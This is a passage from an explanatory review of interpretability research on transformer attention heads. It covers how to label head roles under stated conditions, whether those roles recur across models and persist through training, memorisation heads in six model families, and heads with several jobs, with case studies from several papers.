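Masking the active heads at every step made Llama-3.1-8B almost always fail to repeat the identifier. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of a fixed ranking did much less damage. The comparison favours the active heads, though, because they were chosen at each step after seeing which heads attended to the right token. It shows that a short fixed list misses heads the model needs for particular tokens.

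Lin and colleagues also argue that the active heads are not just different subsets of a larger fixed group. As they extended the fixed list from 20 heads to 100, its Jaccard similarity to the active set fell from 0.35 to 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B. But Jaccard similarity has to be low when one set is much larger than the other. Even if all 13 active heads were in the top 100, it would be only 13/100, or 0.13.

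The reported figures suggest that different heads are active at different tokens. The two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so a similarity of 0.1236 means they share at least 12.4 on average. At least 95% of the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B were therefore in the top 100, which is about a tenth of the model's heads. The same calculation gives at least 89% in each of the other four models. A researcher can reasonably label this group as prompt-retrieval heads, as long as the label does not imply that every head in it retrieves at every token.

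Lin and colleagues found similar changes on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts from the prompt. They counted attention to the relevant facts here, because the answer was not always a direct copy. They also used five heads to select which parts of the text a model could read. Choosing new heads at each step gave a higher F1 score than using a fixed five in Llama-3.1-8B (0.56 vs. 0.51), but a lower one in Llama-3.2-3B (0.50 vs. 0.54).

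### What a label should say

A label should describe a head's role under stated conditions. For example, a researcher could report that removing head 3 in layer 9 of Gemma-2b makes a false capital more likely when the prompt states it in one sentence, and less likely when a passage supports it. The two effects, +0.13 and −0.17, average to −0.02, which would make the head look unimportant. The researcher should therefore report the effects separately. Head 6 in layer 15 has the same effect in both settings, so it can have a broader label, at least for questions about capitals.

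The conditions to report with a label include the kind of fact, the wording of the prompt, the comparison used to assign the label, and the model, because different heads can matter in different models. For example, Kahardipraja and colleagues identified in-context and parametric heads by comparing the open-book and closed-book settings. For prompt-retrieval heads, the researcher should also give the share of tokens at which each head is active.

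The label should also specify the intervention and which other heads were intact. In the two-layer example, the second head promotes the copied answer when the first head is present and the stored answer when it is missing. A researcher can check for this by measuring a head's effect in the full model and again after removing the other heads with the same label. If the effect reverses, the label applies only to the intact model, and removing the heads as a group may not have the effect expected from their separate labels.

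## Checking whether roles recur across models and last through training

A label that holds across prompts may still describe only one model. If head 3 in layer 9 of one model helps recite memorised text, head 3 in layer 9 of another model is no more likely to do so than its neighbours, because all the heads in a layer have the same structure and start with random weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes heads as interchangeable at the start of training and specialised only later. Anyone who claims that a role recurs in another model therefore has to define that role by something other than the head's number.

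### What "the same role" can mean

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways to match heads across models: by function, by position, by when they develop, by how they connect to other heads, and by which region of weight space they occupy. Most of the evidence on recall and composition concerns four simpler comparisons.

| What might recur | Example | What it leaves open |
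|---|---|---|
| Share of heads | Prompt-retrieval heads make up about 3% to 6% of each model Wu and colleagues tested | Whether the heads work in the same way |
| Depth | The top LOCOS heads are in late layers in Qwen3-8B but span the whole of Gemma-3-12B | Whether heads at the same depth do the same job |
| Behaviour | Heads that attend to the previous token appear in Pythia models of several sizes | What the heads write |
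| Effect of removal | Removing one head stops most recitation in Pythia-1B, but Eichin and colleagues found no such head in larger Pythia models | Whether other heads took over |

Trott tested two of his criteria on previous-token heads, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs of each model differed only in their random starting point. In nearly all of them, strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The layer where the heads formed varied more between runs. In Pythia-14M, for example, it was layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so these results don't show that the heads have the same effect on the output.

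Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for matches for every head, whatever its role. They trained 26 small GPT-style designs from scratch, most of them 50 times each. For each head $h$ in one run, they found the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer of each of the other $N-1$ runs and averaged the similarities:

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{h' \in n} \text{sim}(h, h')$$

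Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention grids, averaged over a set of prompts. If a head's best matches in three other runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its stability is 0.7.

In an eight-layer design, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle-layer heads were the least like the other heads in their own layer, which may partly explain the difference. When all the heads in a layer attend alike, any of them makes a good match, so a head can score high even if its particular role doesn't recur.

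The residual stream varied much less between runs than the heads did, so two models can apparently build up similar information while dividing the work differently among their heads. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads more stable in deeper models without noticeably changing how well the models predicted text.

### Heads that matter for memorised text in six model families

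Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) make the broadest comparison of memorisation in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. The 20 models they studied all have public training data and come from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder (trained on code) and three generations of OLMo. They report head overlap for 18 of these models.

They started with each model's 32-extractable sequences. They removed one head at a time, replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and let the model write the continuation again. They scored each head by the share of tokens that changed. (The printed formula counts the tokens that stayed the same, but in the appendix a score of 0.15 means 15% changed.)

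For each type of text, or domain, they took the 20% of heads with the highest scores and compared these sets by Jaccard similarity. Two random sets would share 4% of the model's heads and together cover 36%, so the similarity expected by chance is 4/36, or 11%.

| Model | Two sequences from the same domain | Two different domains | Heads in the top 20% for every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 58% | 46% | 1.56% |
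| Pythia 12B | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| OLMo2 1B | 58% | 52% | 4.69% |
| OLMo2 32B | 91% | 21% | 3.12% |
| OLMo3 7B | 94% | 23% | 0.29% |
| OLMo3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.37% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 84% | 18% | 0.44% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | 0% |

Nearly the same heads mattered for every sequence within a domain, especially in the larger OLMo models, but the overlap between domains was not far above chance. In OLMo3 32B, the similarity between domains was 22%, which means that about 37% of the top heads for one domain were also top heads for another, compared with 20% for random sets.

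Chen and colleagues conclude that heads for different domains separate as models grow. Most of that change occurred between the 1B models and the next size up. In OLMo2, the overlap between domains fell from 52% at 1B to 22% at 7B, then stayed between 19% and 21% up to 32B. This overlap hardly changed with size in OpenLLaMA or OLMo3. Pythia 1B has only 128 heads, so each may have to process more kinds of text. Within domains, overlap rose steadily with size in OLMo2 but not in Pythia, where it was 70% at 2.8B and 68% at 12B.

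The 1.37% of heads that mattered in every domain in OLMo3 32B amount to about 35 of its 2,560 heads. That is too many to be chance, which would produce about one even with only five domains. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads are crucial to memorisation itself, but three of the 18 models had none. In OLMo2 32B, the test must have covered only three domains, because the reported shares of heads that mattered in one or more domains (42.58%), in most (14.30%) and in all (3.12%) add up to exactly 60%, or three times 20%.

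Some domains also had very little memorised text to test. Chen and colleagues planned to sample 10,000 memorised sequences per domain for models with up to 7 billion parameters, but for OLMo1 1B they found fewer than 6,000 in total, only three of them from StackExchange. A ranking based on three sequences would be unreliable and could make domains look more different than they are.

### Memorisation or generation in general?

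Chen and colleagues removed heads only while the models were reciting, so the test does not show whether the shared heads serve memorisation specifically or writing of any kind. A head that the model needs for every sentence would also be important in every domain. Many of the shared heads are in the early and middle layers, where removing a head affects everything the model computes later.

The high overlap within domains has a similar alternative explanation. If a model recites a Python file, the heads that matter might be those it uses to write any Python.

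The scoring adds to the problem. If removing a head changes the fifth token, the model continues from the wrong token and may get the remaining 27 wrong. A head whose removal causes one early error can therefore score as high as a head that the model needs at every step. Replacing a head's output with the average of the other heads' outputs may also add noise, because each head's output passes through its own part of $W_O$, where that average has no particular meaning.

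A fairer test would repeat the ablation on text that the model has not memorised, counting changes from the intact model's output. The two sets of text would need similar logit margins, because a confident prediction is harder to change. If the same 35 heads ranked highest, they would be general-purpose heads. Chen and colleagues compared memorised and unmemorised text in another experiment, which tracked how the next token's probability grew from layer to layer. The probability rose sharply in the late layers for both, which they attribute to generation in general.

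Chen and colleagues also averaged the heads' importance in each layer and compared these profiles across models. Profiles were similar within a family, with an average similarity close to 0.9 in Pythia, and the three OLMo generations resembled one another. Profiles from different families were less alike, and StarCoder's were the most distinct. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to each family's training recipe. However, the comparison can't separate the effects of data, architecture and training method. Without a control, the profiles may also reflect how a family generates text rather than how it memorises.

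### Roles that change during training

A head's role can also change during a single model's training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers of OLMo-7B through 40 training snapshots and the final model. They used 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". To find the circuit for each token, they worked backwards from the model's output and kept only the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold.

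Each head then received the broadest role it qualified for. The last column shows how often a head kept its role from one snapshot to the next.

| Role | Tokens for which the head must be in the circuit more than 10% of the time | Heads in the first snapshot | Heads by the end | Role kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens in the sentences | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | Subjects and answers | 0 | 13 | 45% |
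| Relation-answer | Answers for one relation, such as capitals | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact-answer | The answer to one fact | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | None of the above | 911 | 601 | 96% |

The model started with mostly general heads and added specialised ones later. Fact-answer heads, the closest of these to recall heads, changed most. Between snapshots, 29% of them became inactive and 21% became relation-answer heads. The fact-answer heads in the last snapshot before the final model had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 with those in the final model, so the two sets shared roughly a third of their heads. That snapshot came after 838 billion of the 2,731 billion training tokens, so the comparison covers more than two-thirds of training and does not show rapid change at the end.

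Some of the turnover may come from the definitions, because a change on one fact can be enough to change a head's label. Suppose a relation has 14 facts with one-token answers, and a head is in the circuit for only one of them. Its average for the relation is 1/14, or 7%, which makes it a fact-answer head. If it joins the circuit for a second fact, its average rises to 14% and it becomes a relation-answer head.

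MLP layers kept their roles more consistently than attention heads did, and most remained general throughout. Hakimi and colleagues point out that this comparison is not quite fair. They used a threshold of 90% for MLP layers and 10% for heads, and a whole MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so it is more likely than a single head to contribute to everything.

Other training studies find that a function can last while the heads that perform it change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) retested the heads at each checkpoint of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Induction appeared early in all three models, but some of the dominant induction heads later lost the pattern and others took their place. Heads that became attention sinks, however, remained sinks, and their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia and from 11 to 202 in OLMo.

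Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, then gradually lost that behaviour as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no heads change the other way. A researcher who labelled these heads at an early checkpoint would have correctly called them induction heads, but the label would no longer fit later in training.

### Heads that memorise short phrases

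Researchers can follow every head in a very small model. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. They removed each head in turn, searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose prediction worsened most, and looked for patterns in those tokens.

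Two heads attended to the previous token, one to the current token, and two were induction heads. The remaining 11 were "multigram" heads, which helped predict common sequences of a few tokens, sometimes with gaps. One completed phrases from news reports, such as "Associated Press", and verb phrases such as "prevent … from". Three specialised in pairs, such as opening and closing brackets or "neither … nor".

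Wang and colleagues also measured how complex each head was. They made small random changes to its weights, kept the rest of the model fixed, and measured how much the loss rose:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average loss after the changes} - \text{original loss}\bigr)$$

The constants $n$ and $\beta$ set the scale. A high value means the head needs precise weights, as it would if it stored many separate phrases. The heads had similar values early in training and then diverged. In the second layer, induction heads and the main bracket-matching head ended with low values, while heads that had memorised more phrases ended with higher ones. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads using only how these values changed during training, the groups matched the types they had assigned from the text.

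This is one of the clearest separations between heads that store content and heads that apply a rule. It does not carry over directly to large models, because the model studied had no MLP layers and its heads had to store most of the phrases themselves. The induction heads retrieve from the prompt rather than compose new answers. "Multigram" was also the default label for any head that did not fit another type.

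Some heads changed roles during training. After 8,500 training steps, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By step 50,000, a second-layer head did this instead, and the first head predicted "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago". Both previous-token heads initially predicted short phrases. Some first-layer multigram heads stopped predicting simple phrases and began to support second-layer heads, including one that matches nested brackets. A head can therefore start by memorising phrases and later become part of a circuit that applies a rule.

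### Many heads have several jobs

A fully trained head may also do different things on different text. Researchers can look for this with sparse autoencoders without first choosing a task. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable pattern, such as a repeated name.

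Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined head outputs of each layer in GPT-2 small. Each feature is a long vector with one segment per head, and the length of a segment indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. A person then inspected the ten features that each of the model's 144 heads wrote most strongly.

| The head's ten strongest features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
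| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| In exactly two categories | 4 | 2.7% |
| More mixed | 118 | 82% |

About 90% of the heads appear to do more than one job. An ablation confirmed this for a head in layer 10 that had features for both copying numbers and completing web addresses. Removing it raised the loss on both tasks much more than removing neighbouring heads did.

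Some heads in the Mary and John circuit had no features that matched their known roles. Those roles may be a small part of what the heads do, and a study limited to Mary and John prompts could not show this.

The count is approximate. Ten features may not cover a head's rarer jobs, so some of the 14 apparent specialists may do more than one thing. There may also be more specialists than counted, because features that look unrelated to a reader may be examples of one general job.

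### Case studies from a larger model

Anthropic researchers encountered both situations in Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows where a head attends across a wide range of text and breaks down the head's attention scores and outputs into features.

An early-layer head that previous work had linked to measuring line width has three functions. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, between the pieces of a long word, and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". To check that these functions differ in the head's internal activity and not only in the text, Luger and colleagues plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. Each function formed a separate cluster. The description "attends between the parts of a year" was incomplete, because when they tried different years in the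 same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

Another head was known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the text that activated it most strongly contained such questions. It also responded when the model was about to classify a sentiment or name the next speaker in a dialogue. This time the plots showed one continuous cloud. The head always copied what it attended to, which seemed to be whatever content the model had marked as relevant. Features for "relevant content" in different settings were nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced, but their best guess is that the head has one general job, even though sorting its features by topic could easily suggest several.

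The researchers only partly understood a third head, which attends to items that don't belong. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. The head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

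### Is a head the right unit?

Researchers can measure and remove each head separately, which makes heads convenient to study, but a head is often a poor unit to label. Luger and colleagues explain how one head can do unrelated jobs. It can write in many directions, and later components can read each direction separately. An MLP neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. This explanation also fits the conflict experiments, in which some heads switched which answer they supported when the false claim came in a passage.

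One job may also be spread across several heads, though Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Existing methods try to solve both problems by replacing a layer's heads with many smaller units that each write in one direction. This can separate unrelated jobs but can also divide a single job, such as copying any word, into many pieces. As a more modest test, Luger and colleagues suggest splitting a head that has several jobs into separate heads and checking that their combined output matches the original head's.

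The choice of unit affects how to read a failed double dissociation. Suppose a head recalls facts by writing in one set of directions and helps combine them by writing in another. Removing the whole head harms both tasks, so the head looks general-purpose even though its two functions are separate. Removing one set of directions at a time could show the separation. Merullo and colleagues edited single directions in GPT-2 small, which shows that such precise interventions are possible, at least when a researcher already knows which connection to look for.
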